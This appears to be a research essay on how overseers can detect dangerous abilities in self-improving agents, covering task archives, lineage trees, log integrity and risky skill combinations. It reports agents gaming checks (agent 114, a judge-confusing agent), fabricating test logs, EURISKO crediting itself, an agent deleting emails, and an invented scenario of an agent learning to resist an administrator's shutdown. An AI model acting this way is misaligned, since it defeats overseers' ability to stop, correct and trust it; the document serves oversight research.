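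In one run, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. The failures influenced later tasks. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model still proposed tasks that involved crossing platforms, but no longer any that involved pushing something across them. When Faldor and colleagues hid the failed tasks from the model, it kept proposing similar ones, and the robot learned only seven tasks.

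An overseer can use these labels as she would Voyager's list of failed tasks. But labeling a task as failed also steers OMNI-EPIC away from the missing ability, so new tasks may stop requiring it. If the agent then gains the ability through other practice, the archive won't record it, so she has to rerun the old failed tasks herself.

### What newer systems leave to read

Developers now generate environments in bulk to train language-model agents. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments based on everyday situations, each consisting of code and a database, and the code is public. The database makes it easy to check what an agent changed. When a language model narrates the world instead, the only record is a transcript.

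Several systems adjust their tasks to the learner:

- In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the system validates each proposed task and obtains a correct answer, so anyone who saves the tasks can also tell which ones the model solved.
- *GenEnv* (2025) rewards the task generator when the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target. As the agent improved, the tasks came to require more complex combinations of tools and longer chains of steps.
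- *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests an agent after each round of training and uses its success rates to decide what the next tasks should practise.
- In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D scenes and makes them harder or easier according to how another agent fares in them.

These systems already compute success rates for training, so an overseer could read them without measuring anything more. If the average difficulty of GenEnv's tasks doubled while the agent's success rate stayed near its target, the agent would have improved a great deal, though the success rate alone wouldn't show it. However, such a curriculum mostly follows the agent's ability. GenEnv raises the difficulty after the agent has improved, so the difficulty may reveal a change promptly but can't give much advance warning of it.

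Published environments may also have been filtered before release. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) kept roughly 30% of an existing collection after removing environments with unreliable checks. This filtering is sensible for training, but an overseer also needs the discarded tasks, with the date of each task and the reason it was dropped.

### A reading procedure for tasks

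An overseer with those files could read them in five steps. Researchers have used several of them to improve training data, though apparently not to watch for dangerous capabilities.

1. Sort the tasks by what they demand. A task about a bakery's accounts and one about a hospital's rota may both require the agent to find a password. A language model can do much of the sorting. In *MintAct* (2026), a model reads each recorded attempt at a task and names the specific abilities it involves, deliberately listing too many so as to miss few.
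2. Separate proposed, failed and solved tasks. A proposed task shows only that the system thought of something. A failed task shows that it has started to practise. A solved task may show an ability, if the success test is sound.
3. Watch for a demand that moves from failed to solved. To catch this, run the current agent on the old failed tasks at every snapshot.
4. Check that the success test measures what the description says.
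5. Look for environments that reward harmful shortcuts.

The fourth step takes the most work, because generated success tests are often wrong. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with OMNI-EPIC's success function only 72.7% of the time.

Faldor and colleagues published the code for many of their tasks, and two of them show how such errors arise. In one, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. The test calculates a value named `cube_distance_to_target_zone`, but the function it calls measures the distance from the robot to the zone, so a robot that walks into the zone without the cube would pass. The reward contains the same mistake, so training would encourage this behavior. In the other, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The test checks only whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that touches it from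 the ground would also pass.

Tests can also fail correct solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this a false negative, as opposed to a false positive, where a wrong solution passes. A broken environment has the same effect as a false negative. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks could actually be carried out in web environments that language models had generated without further checks. An overseer who took every failure there as a lack of ability would often have been wrong, because the website itself was broken.

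For early warning, a false negative is worse than a false positive because it leaves the overseer believing that a dangerous ability is still missing, so she has little reason to look for it. A false positive takes up some of her time, but she will discover the error when she investigates the apparent new ability.

### Environments that teach cheating

A faulty test does more harm if the agent trains on it, because the agent is rewarded for exploiting the fault and may get better at finding other faults. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, an agent learned to pass tasks it hadn't done by writing text that confused the language model judging its work. The researchers stopped this by adding another check.

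Sometimes the shortcut is itself a worrying skill. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions generated tasks in which the agent was supposed to use programs without seeing inside them, but had free access to the program files and could reverse-engineer them. People also use reverse engineering to look for security holes, so a task with an ordinary description could reward the agent for practicing part of an attack.

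Beam's developers looked for such faults by giving an agent a full list of known ways to cheat and telling it to try them on each task. They then removed every task where a cheat worked. An overseer could use the same method but keep the removed tasks, along with any earlier attempts at them, to check whether the system had already been exploiting the faults. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead extends environments so that a program can reliably detect when an agent cheats, though only in the ways the designers made detectable.

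A task that sounds dangerous, on the other hand, may have a harmless purpose. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break working computer environments to produce examples of errors. A filter that flagged the word "sabotage" would constantly raise false alarms there.

### An invented series of tasks

Suppose a coding agent generates its own tasks in a sealed environment. Its overseer relies on being able to stop it, so she fears that it might learn to keep working after people have stopped it. The table shows six of its tasks, all about finishing a long calculation. The dates and results are invented.

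| Proposed | Task | What interrupts the work | Recorded result | Reader's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Restart the calculation after it crashes | A fault | Solved on 2 March | None |
| 9 March | Resume after the machine reboots | A fault | Solved on 11 March | None |
| 16 March | Continue on a second machine when the first loses power | A fault | Failed, then solved on 27 March | None |
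| 23 March | Finish although a clean-up program keeps ending the calculation | A program, on purpose | Failed | Raise a query |
| 30 March | Finish after an administrator ends the calculation | A person, on purpose | Solved on 31 March | Check the success test |
| 6 April | Finish after an administrator ends the calculation and deletes the copies she finds | A person, on purpose | Failed, then solved on 20 April | Sound the alarm |

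The reader has good reason to raise a query on 23 March. Until then, the agent had been practising recovery from accidents, which is ordinary reliability work. That day, it set itself the task of overcoming a deliberate stop. It can't do this yet, so no saved skill would show anything wrong. The reader could ask why the generator chose the task. OMNI-EPIC's prompt has the model write out its reasoning before each task description, so the reader could start with a log of that reasoning, although the stated reason may not be the real one.

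The result on 31 March may not show the feared ability, because the success test checks only that a file of results exists. The agent also finished in eight minutes, before the simulated administrator was due to act at ten. When the reader makes the administrator act after one minute instead, the agent fails.

On 20 April, four weeks after the reader's query, the agent solves the hardest version under a sound test. She reruns the tasks it failed on 23 and 30 March, and it now solves both. Had she read only the skill library, she would have had no warning before then.

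The pattern is easy to see here because the table shows only these six tasks. The agent might have generated several hundred in those weeks, and a reader who sorted them by topic would have filed all six under reliability. She noticed the change because she had written down in advance which demand she feared and had sorted the tasks by what interrupts the work. She could have raised a query a week earlier, when the agent began moving work to a second machine, but by the same rule she would also have had to query many routine backup exercises.

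### When harmless tasks teach general skills

An agent might also become dangerous by practising harmless tasks. People who solve many puzzles get better at puzzles they have never seen, and patience with a long debugging job is just as useful in a long attack. Reading the environments' code would not reveal this problem.

Some evidence supports this objection. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* sorted command-line tasks into eight domains and trained a model on about 800 tasks from just two of them, debugging and systems work. The model also improved in domains it hadn't practised, such as data handling and numerical work.

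To see what this kind of training had changed, its researchers had a language model record which of 60 low-level skills the agent used on each of 589 test tasks, before and after training. The agent used much the same skills overall but changed which ones it used on a given task. The skills used in an attempt barely predicted whether it succeeded. The agent's behavior, such as whether it repeated itself or checked its work before finishing, was a better but still modest predictor. Sorting tasks by the skills they demand will therefore miss part of what the agent learns from them.

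The objection is less serious for POET and OMNI-EPIC, which train a separate controller for each task, than for language-model agents, where one model learns from every task and a habit learned on one can carry over to all the others.

Still, the experiment shows only that training on one kind of command-line work can improve performance on another. It doesn't show that an agent can learn to break into networks by fixing bugs. The model trained on two domains also did worse overall than models trained on more domains. An agent that needs a specific dangerous technique will often have to practise something close to it, and that practice can appear in the archive.

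An overseer can also measure how much an agent's general practice improves a dangerous ability. She writes a small set of tasks that require the ability, keeps them out of the system's training, and tests every snapshot of the agent on them. If the scores rise while none of the agent's own tasks require the ability, the agent is learning it from tasks that look harmless, and she should no longer be reassured when the archive contains no dangerous tasks.

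## Tracing where a behaviour came from and whether the record can be trusted

When scores on those held-out tests rise, the overseer will want to know which change to the agent caused the increase. If the system stores a lineage, she can trace the ability to the version where it first appeared, and then work out which other versions may have inherited it and which ones she has to remove.

### An invented family tree

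Suppose a coding agent produces edited copies of itself. On 11 May its overseer finds that agent 8 can get into a test machine that nobody gave it a password for, so she runs the same test on every stored agent.

| Agent | Created | Parent | Also learned from | Coding score | Gets into the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 May | None | None | 20% | No |
| 2 | 2 May | 1 | None | 27% | No |
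| 3 | 3 May | 1 | None | 17% | Yes |
| 4 | 5 May | 2 | None | 31% | No |
| 5 | 6 May | 3 | None | 29% | Yes |
| 6 | 8 May | 3 | None | 25% | No |
| 7 | 9 May | 4 | Agent 5's logs | 38% | Yes |
| 8 | 11 May | 5 | None | 41% | Yes |

Agent 8 descends from agents 5, 3 and 1. Agent 1 fails the test and agent 3 passes it, so the ability came from the edit that produced agent 3, eight days before the overseer noticed it. Agent 3 had the lowest coding score in the tree, so she would have missed it if she had read only the highest-scoring agents.

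Deleting agent 8 would leave agents 3 and 5, which can do the same thing. Agent 6 fails the test, but only because a later edit stops the inherited code from running, and another edit could make it run again. She should therefore remove all of agent 3's descendants.

She also has to remove agent 7. All its ancestors fail the test, but it edited itself after studying agent 5's logs. Some current systems are designed to let agents learn from other branches in this way. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent study how an agent from another branch attempted the same task, then adapt the useful part to its own code. Their system attaches the new agent to only one of the two branches, so its recorded ancestry doesn't show the connection to the other. Comparing the code may not reveal the connection either, because the agent doesn't copy any files. The overseer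 therefore needs a log of everything an agent consulted while editing itself.

Rolling back to agents 1, 2 and 4 is fairly easy if the edits changed only prompts, tools and code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as typically easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. Reversing an agent's actions is harder. If agent 8 has emailed a password to someone, restoring agent 4 won't undo that. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes a system called Shepherd that can roll back an agent's work, but only where the effects are reversible.

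In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which automatically undid a system's changes to itself unless the system had earned reward faster since making them. Such a rule protects performance, so it would keep a dangerous ability that increased reward.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine grows its tree

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores a real tree of this kind. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. The language model stays frozen while the agent's code changes in the following loop:

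1. Choose a parent. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. Propose a change. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and suggests one new feature.
3. Make the change. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent. It tries 10 tasks, and 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, it goes on to 200 tasks if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two.
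5. Store or discard it. The system discards agents that don't run or can no longer edit code, and keeps all the others, however low their scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. These scores are now out of date. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the best agent reached 30.7%, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.3% with a newer model. Much of the difference comes from the newer model, which scored 50.8% before its agent code had evolved.

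The tree still shows where the improvement came from. The original agent could only overwrite whole files. Agent 24 gained a command for replacing a specific piece of text, and many later improvements built on it. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents.

In a control run, the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working version. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a later analysis of the published results, reports that this run reached only 23%. Low-scoring ancestors therefore seem to matter in real runs too, and an overseer who deletes them from her copy of the record may be unable to trace where a later ability came from.

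### A perfect score after two changes

The cheating case mentioned earlier began with an ordinary fault. When the model was given a very long history of tool use, it sometimes made up a command and its result instead of running one. In one example from Sakana AI, the agent produced a log of passing tests that it had never run. It later read that log and concluded that its code changes had been tested.

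To stop agents from inventing tool use, the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations and scored every agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned one point if it invented no tool use, and only agents that earned this point could get up to one more for using real tools throughout.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved their logging of tool use, which made invented results easier to detect, and then tried several ways of removing those results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it defeated the measure without fixing the fault, despite an explicit instruction not to change something the measure relied on.

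The researchers could use the stored lineage to compare the edit that produced agent 114, which cheated, with the edits that led to agent 96. A table of scores alone would have ranked agent 114 first.

Someone still had to open the edit and understand what it did, and its comments read like those of a routine clean-up. An overseer could plan to read every edit that sharply raises a score, which would probably have caught agent 114. This rule would also flag genuine improvements, so she would still have to judge whether each edit was cheating.

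This is the best available evidence that people can use a lineage to explain a suspicious result. It is much weaker evidence about early warning, since the agent had already cheated when Zhang and colleagues found it. They also describe the case as one example and don't report how many other agents cheated or how many they inspected.

### Predicting what an agent's descendants will do

An overseer would get more warning if she could tell which branches were likely to become dangerous. The obvious guess is that the most capable agents will have the most capable descendants. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that a better coder will be better at improving itself, because an agent edits itself by writing code.

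*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) disputes this, reporting a mismatch between an agent's score on coding benchmarks and its potential for further self-improvement. As The Decoder explains, an agent that does well now may have weaker descendants than a less capable one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agent to edit by scoring whole branches.

For each agent, it counts the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved (S) and failed (F). It then draws a random number from the distribution

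Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)),

where κ is a setting that controls how widely the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The average draw is (1 + S) / (2 + S + F), which is close to the branch's overall success rate. Branches with few results vary more, so they still get some chances.

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 52 of 80. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 40%. But with descendants included, A's branch solves 32 of 100 tasks and B's solves 60 of 100, so the draws average about 32% for A and 60% for B, and B will usually be the next parent.

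Branch scores are useful to an overseer mainly as a reason not to concentrate on the top-scoring agents. They give her little advance warning, because a new agent has no descendants yet. A branch's average can also hide one worrying descendant, so she would also want to record each branch's highest result on her tests for dangerous abilities. The Huxley-Gödel Machine measured only coding, and it is unknown whether branch scores would predict a dangerous ability.

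*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether an agent has become better at improving agents. An earlier and a later version each improve the same starting program. If the later version's results are better on unseen tasks, it has probably become the better improver. The test can be inconclusive. In one case, a discovered agent and a human-designed one finished at 0.780 and 0.782, with three runs each. The result may also depend on the model, since one self-improved program helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

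Forecasting the effect of a single edit may be easier. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) used such forecasts to guide a self-improving agent before it made each edit. In a typical run, the descendants' average success rate on ten preliminary tasks rose from 17.0% to 29.5%, and the share of descendants that solved at least four of them rose from 5% to 45%. The predictions must have contained some useful information, but these figures measure how much they helped the search, not how often they were right.

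### When nobody recorded the borrowing

If several agents share code and nobody logs the transfers, an overseer has to reconstruct the code's lineage afterwards. Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested how well a program can do this. They planted an unsafe change in one agent that made it handle a certain kind of request without asking for confirmation. Other agents then copied and rewrote the code, sometimes through intermediaries, and some unrelated agents received the same fault independently.

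The tracing program had the agents' old versions and their dates, but no record of who had copied from whom. It worked as follows:

1. Find the earliest unsafe version of the affected agent.
2. Pick the three other agents with the most similar code for the relevant function.
3. From each, take the first unsafe version and the most similar version. Insert their code into the affected agent's program, one at a time.
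4. Run the program on 23 fixed inputs and the safety test. Keep a candidate only if the program responds exactly as before.
5. Choose the best match, usually the earliest one, and repeat the search from that agent until no earlier match turns up.

Matching behaviour against every stored version and repeating the search found the exact agent and version, or correctly reported that there was no outside source, in 153 of 158 cases. Without repeating the search, the method got 122 right, and its errors were often from stopping at an intermediary. Blaming whichever agent had been unsafe first got 67 right, and comparing the text of whole programs got 33.

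An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the oldest or most similar-looking example is the source. Tracing was easier in the experiment because Yu and Cui knew which function to examine and had a reliable test for the fault. An overseer who notices a vague new ability may have neither.

The program did badly when part of the record was missing. In the 135 cases with an outside source, the researchers deleted that source's archive and ran the search again. The program wrongly named another agent as the source 128 times and reported no outside source only seven times. An overseer with an incomplete record could easily remove the wrong branch and believe she had dealt with the problem.

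She can avoid much of this work by logging each transfer when it happens. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that most records of origin are static logs, which don't track what was derived from what in the way needed for deletion and rollback. Those links are especially likely to disappear when an agent merges or condenses its memories.

### Records that the system writes about itself

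The system under inspection often writes the names, descriptions, comments and logs that an inspector reads. These can be wrong without any intention to deceive. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine invented test results that misled the agent itself. Unsafe skills that an agent has written for itself can also look legitimate to most reviewers.

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, shows that credit for a discovery can be unreliable too. It wrote its own rules of thumb and rated them by how much they contributed. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, reported that one new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. He and his colleagues found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. The program could edit any safeguard they added, so they eventually stopped it from modifying a small part of the code.

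A log can also lose the instruction an overseer most needs to see. Sheth and colleagues relay a report of an OpenClaw agent that had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, its software condensed the contents and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. An overseer who later read only the condensed memory would not have seen the rule the agent had broken.

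### When inspection changes what survives

When an overseer deletes the items her inspection flags, she also changes what she will inspect next, because the surviving items in an open-ended search become the parents of later ones.

Suppose a search holds 100 harmful scripts, of which 90 are plainly written and ten happen to be written in a way that an inspector usually misses. She catches 90% of the plain scripts and 10% of the others, so she removes 82 and leaves nine of each kind. If the search then replaces the removed scripts with copies of the survivors, half of the next hundred will be hard to spot.

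Her inspection catches 50% of that second batch. It catches 18% of the third and about 11% of the fourth. No script has tried to hide anything, and she still has 100 harmful scripts, but the number of flags has fallen from 82 to 11 and she may think the problem is nearly solved. (In a real search, harmless scripts would probably take some of the vacant places, so deleting could still do some good. The falling number of flags wouldn't tell her how much.)

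This can happen within a round or two, as it did when Lan and Xiao used a program to rewrite malicious skills. Their program was built to select for evasion, so an ordinary search would probably take longer.

The overseer can reduce the problem by using one set of checks to decide which items to remove and a separate set only to measure what is there. Results from the second set never affect which items are kept. She could divide several checks from *Practice Makes Unsafe* and the audits described earlier between the two sets, provided they don't all miss the same things.

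*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) used such a separation to measure coding ability. The researchers withheld a set of audit tasks from the process that generated and approved changes, then tested every valid candidate on them, including those the process had rejected. Many candidates appeared to reach the target improvement, but the process adopted only two. An overseer who tested only the adopted versions would have missed abilities the system had already produced.

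Even checks withheld from the search can become less reliable with reuse. If a researcher restarts the search with new settings whenever these checks trigger an alarm, and continues until a run triggers none, she is selecting runs that pass them. She needs new checks after each restart, whether she responds to the alarm by quarantining items or by stopping the whole system.

### Keeping a record that the system can't rewrite

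The most useful protection is to have software outside the agent's control write the log. If an agent reports that its tests passed, the sandbox should have its own record of whether the test program ran and what it returned. A mismatch between the report and the record is a clear warning, and a program can check for it automatically.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can edit their own code but not the process that chooses parents and maintains the archive. This makes the family tree more trustworthy than anything the agents write about themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might edit that process too. That would remove this protection unless someone kept a separate copy of the tree. They also suggest including a component that agents can't modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

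Hiding the checks also helps. While agents were editing themselves, the researchers hid the functions that detected invented tool use, and they report that agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. But agent 114 cheated in a run where the functions were hidden, so hiding a check isn't enough if the agent can alter the evidence the check relies on.

Besides keeping snapshots out of the agent's reach, the overseer can compute a hash for each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If each snapshot also includes the previous snapshot's hash, nobody can alter an old snapshot without causing a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one. Matching hashes show that a log hasn't changed since someone saved it, but not that it was true when saved, so the overseer still needs the outside record of what the agent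 did.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes building the whole agent around its log. In this design, called ActiveGraph, the log records each change to the agent's rules as an event, so a person can replay a run from before the change and see where the agent's behaviour diverged. The paper states that the design hasn't been tested on a self-improving agent.

### Why running it again may not settle the matter

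To check whether an edit caused a new ability, the overseer could remove the edit and repeat the search from that point. Sheth and colleagues explain that this is difficult in open-ended systems because small differences early in a run can lead to large ones later, and because it is hard to recreate every intermediate state and every response from the environment. If the ability fails to appear in the second run, the missing edit may be the reason, or the search may have taken a different path for other reasons.

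She would need to compare how often the ability appeared in several runs with the edit and several without it. That could take a long time, since one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The later analysis of its results used the published figures without repeating the experiment. Zhang and colleagues also used commercial models through their providers' interfaces, so anyone repeating the run depends on those providers keeping the same versions available.

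Testing saved agents takes much less computation than repeating the search that produced them. In the invented family tree, the overseer could take agent 3, reverse only the edit that created it, and see whether the agent still gets into the machine. If it doesn't, she has good evidence that the edit matters to that agent. She still won't know whether the search would have found another way in without the edit.

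## Checking for skills that are dangerous only together

An overseer may trace a dangerous ability to a single edit and still find nothing wrong with the edit, because the danger can come from composition, the joint use of several skills. For example, the edit might add a message-sending skill to a library that already has a skill for reading private files. Neither skill is harmful alone, but an agent with both can read a private file and send it to a stranger.

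### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Suppose an agent may use any of its skills, alone or together. Its skills can each be safe alone but dangerous in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but an agent with both can. If every permitted combination is safe, however, each skill must be safe too, because using one skill alone counts as a permitted combination.

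The proof uses the closure of a set A, written cl(A), which is everything an agent can reach from A by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. If every rule had a single ingredient, cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), so joining two safe sets would always give a safe one. When a rule needs two or more ingredients, the joined set can reach something forbidden that neither set could reach alone. Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6% of about 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools. Those runs were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint requirements are common but doesn't estimate how often they lead to harm.

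In this framework, every subset of a safe set is also safe, because removing capabilities can't enlarge the closure. This assumes that no skill restrains another. A real library might contain a skill that strips passwords from outgoing messages, and deleting it would make the library more dangerous. An overseer should therefore repeat the checks after skills are removed as well as after they are added.

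### How fast the combinations grow

The number of ways to choose k skills from n is n! / (k!(n − k)!). For 100 skills this gives 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and for 1,000 skills it gives 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At one minute per test, testing every pair from 1,000 skills would take 347 days, and testing every triple would take 316 years. If the agent then wrote one more skill, it would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples.

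Small risks also add up across so many combinations. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, define the risk of a path through several skills as a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that harm results if it does. If N paths have an average risk r, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is roughly

1 − (1 − r)^N.

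With one path for each of the 499,500 pairs and a risk of one in a million per path, the chance is about 39%. (Real failures aren't independent, and the researchers offer the formula only as a rough way of accounting for risk.)

Since the overseer can't test everything, she has to decide which combinations deserve a test.

### Following the calls

The easiest way to choose pairs is to draw a call graph, a diagram with an arrow from each skill to every skill that its code calls. If each of 1,000 skills calls three others, only 3,000 pairs are directly connected, or 0.6% of the possible pairs. The graph also shows which skills an edit affects. In the earlier `check_services` example, a reader could have followed the graph straight to the altered `open_session`.

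An agent can combine a skill that reads private files with one that sends messages even if neither skill calls the other. The agent runs the first, reads the result, and decides to run the second. Xie and colleagues therefore count two skills as linked whenever the output or side effects of one influence how the agent uses or judges the other. No program can find all such links in the code, because some exist only for a particular task.

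The SCR-Bench benchmark tests three kinds of link between skills in simulated environments. In the first, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. There are 150 pairs of skills, in areas such as access permissions, device control and network settings. Each of nine models tried each pair five times under several conditions. An attempt counted as harmful only if the second skill changed the target the first had found.

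No attempts were harmful when the agent had only the discovery skill, and about 1.4% were when it had only the acting skill. When it had both skills and the task was worded neutrally, the average rose to 33.6%. The single-skill figures are low partly because the scoring requires one skill to find the target and the other to act on it. The differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in 91.5% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed it in none. An overseer who swaps the model behind an agent would therefore need to repeat the combination tests, even if the skill library hasn't changed.

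The second kind of link is trust. Five models each made 401 decisions about whether to install a harmful skill. Without an endorsement, four of them never installed it, and the fifth did so in 5.5% of cases. When a review skill had first endorsed it, two models installed it every time, two did so in over 96% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2%. A call graph would not show this link, since the review skill only produces an opinion.

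The third kind of link concerns permission, and the evidence for it is weaker. Ten models approved 15.7% of risky requests after reading unrelated material and 34.0% after a skill produced favourable advice but no authorisation. But an ordinary description of the task, with no advice from any skill, raised approvals to 27.0%, so much of the increase may come from having relevant background rather than from combining skills.

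Every SCR-Bench case was designed to be harmful if an agent combined the skills in it. The results show how readily agents do this, but not how many dangerous pairs a real library contains.

### Labelling what each skill can do

To estimate that number, an overseer can label each skill by what it reads, changes and sends, then look for combinations of labels that would permit a forbidden flow. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, did this for 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their system, SkillReact, works as follows:

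1. Search each skill's code and text for patterns that suggest any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network, starting programs or using login details.
2. Compare the labels with ten forbidden combinations. Reading files and sending data, for instance, together make it possible to leak files.
3. Set aside every skill that already matches a forbidden combination alone.
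4. Pair up the remaining skills and flag any pair whose labels together match.

Step 3 removed 869 skills, more than half. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them, or 22%.

Most of those flags were wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 flagged cases for each forbidden combination, 200 in all. Two language models gave an opinion on each case, and a person then decided whether the risk was real. A risk counted as real if both skills had the labelled capabilities and could plausibly cause the harm together, whether or not anyone had used them that way. After weighting by how common each combination was, about 18% of the flags were correct (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). On the researchers' assumptions, roughly 4% of all the pairs carry a real risk that no check of single skills could find.

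The labels were poor. The researchers compared them with a language model's labels on a sample of 50 skills. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.17 and was only 0.03 for file reading. Yet 72% of the flagged pairs matched the combination of file reading and network sending. The patterns can match a sentence in a manual as easily as working code, so a skill whose description includes "no API keys needed" may be labeled as using login details.

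The human check has weaknesses too. One person did it after seeing both models' verdicts, and upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed. It also covered only flagged pairs, so nobody knows how many dangerous pairs the patterns missed. An overseer could improve the labels by requiring evidence for each. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (2026) did this for 252 public skills, accepting a risk label only if something observable in the skill's own files supported it.

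Early warning depends on checking the effect of each new skill. SkillReact's average skill forms a flagged pair with about 145 of the 650 others, and perhaps 26 of those pairs carry a real risk. That is too many pairs to review every time a skill is added. Wang and colleagues also propose a faster check, which takes less than a millisecond and gives a warning only when a new skill completes a forbidden combination that the whole library didn't already contain. But this check soon stops giving warnings as a library grows, because once the stored skills together have all eight labels, the library already contains every forbidden combination.

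Labels also show only that the skills needed for a leak are present, not whether private data ever reaches the skill that sends data out. The overseer could check this by marking private data in a test environment and recording where it goes, but she would see only the flows that her tests cause.

### Asking a planner for the worst

A more exact method is to write down what each skill needs before it can run (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). The overseer gives these to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal, and sets the forbidden state as the goal. If the planner succeeds, she gets the full sequence and can check whether it would work in practice.

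A few systems already store skills in a form a planner can use. For example, *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists ContractSkill, whose skills come with written preconditions and effects. For most libraries, someone would have to add these. A language model could draft them, but the planner couldn't account for any effect the draft left out.

The search can also be very slow. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when a list of true-or-false facts describes the world. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Forty facts allow about 1.1 trillion states. Planners often do well in practice because most real problems require searching only a small fraction of the states. An overseer can therefore set a time limit, as long as she records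 a search that runs out of time as "unknown" and never as "safe".

The problem becomes easy if an agent never loses anything it gains. For each rule, Spera's algorithm counts the ingredients the agent still lacks and lowers the count whenever the agent gains one. When the count reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's results to the list of what the agent has. Its running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the rules.

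An overseer can use this shortcut even when skills remove things, by ignoring the removals. If no skill requires something to be absent, the shortcut can't miss a danger that the full search would find. It may raise false alarms, because it treats the agent as still having things it would have lost.

### Five skills, two methods

Suppose an office assistant has the five invented skills below. Its overseer fears that somebody outside the company will receive a manager's private notes.

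| Skill | Reads | Changes | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summarise_notes` | The private notes | Puts a summary in the workspace | Nothing |
| `send_message` | The workspace and the address book | Nothing | Text to anyone in the address book |
| `add_contact` | Meeting invitations | Adds the inviter to the address book | Nothing |
| `draw_chart` | Public sales figures | Puts a chart in the workspace | Nothing |
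| `book_room` | The room timetable | The room timetable | Nothing |

The agent wrote `add_contact` last. Before that, the address book held only colleagues.

The overseer's label check flags any pair in which one skill reads private data and the other sends something. It flags `summarise_notes` with `send_message` as soon as both exist. The overseer sees that messages can go only to colleagues and dismisses the flag, which is correct at the time. When the agent adds `add_contact` a month later, the check raises no new flag, because that skill neither reads private data nor sends anything. Of the ten pairs in the full library, the check still flags only the one she dismissed.

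For the planner, she writes three rules. (The other two skills seem irrelevant.)

1. `summarise_notes`: private notes → summary in the workspace.
2. `add_contact`: invitation from an outsider → outsider in the address book.
3. `send_message`: summary in the workspace and outsider in the address book → outsider has private text.

An outsider has sent an invitation, so the agent starts with the notes and the invitation. In the first round, rules 1 and 2 add the summary and the new contact. In the second, rule 3 produces the leak.

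All ten pairs are safe, because any two skills leave a step of the leak missing. Exactly one of the ten triples is dangerous, but a search limited to pairs, like SkillReact's, would have found nothing dangerous in the library if it had used these more exact rules.

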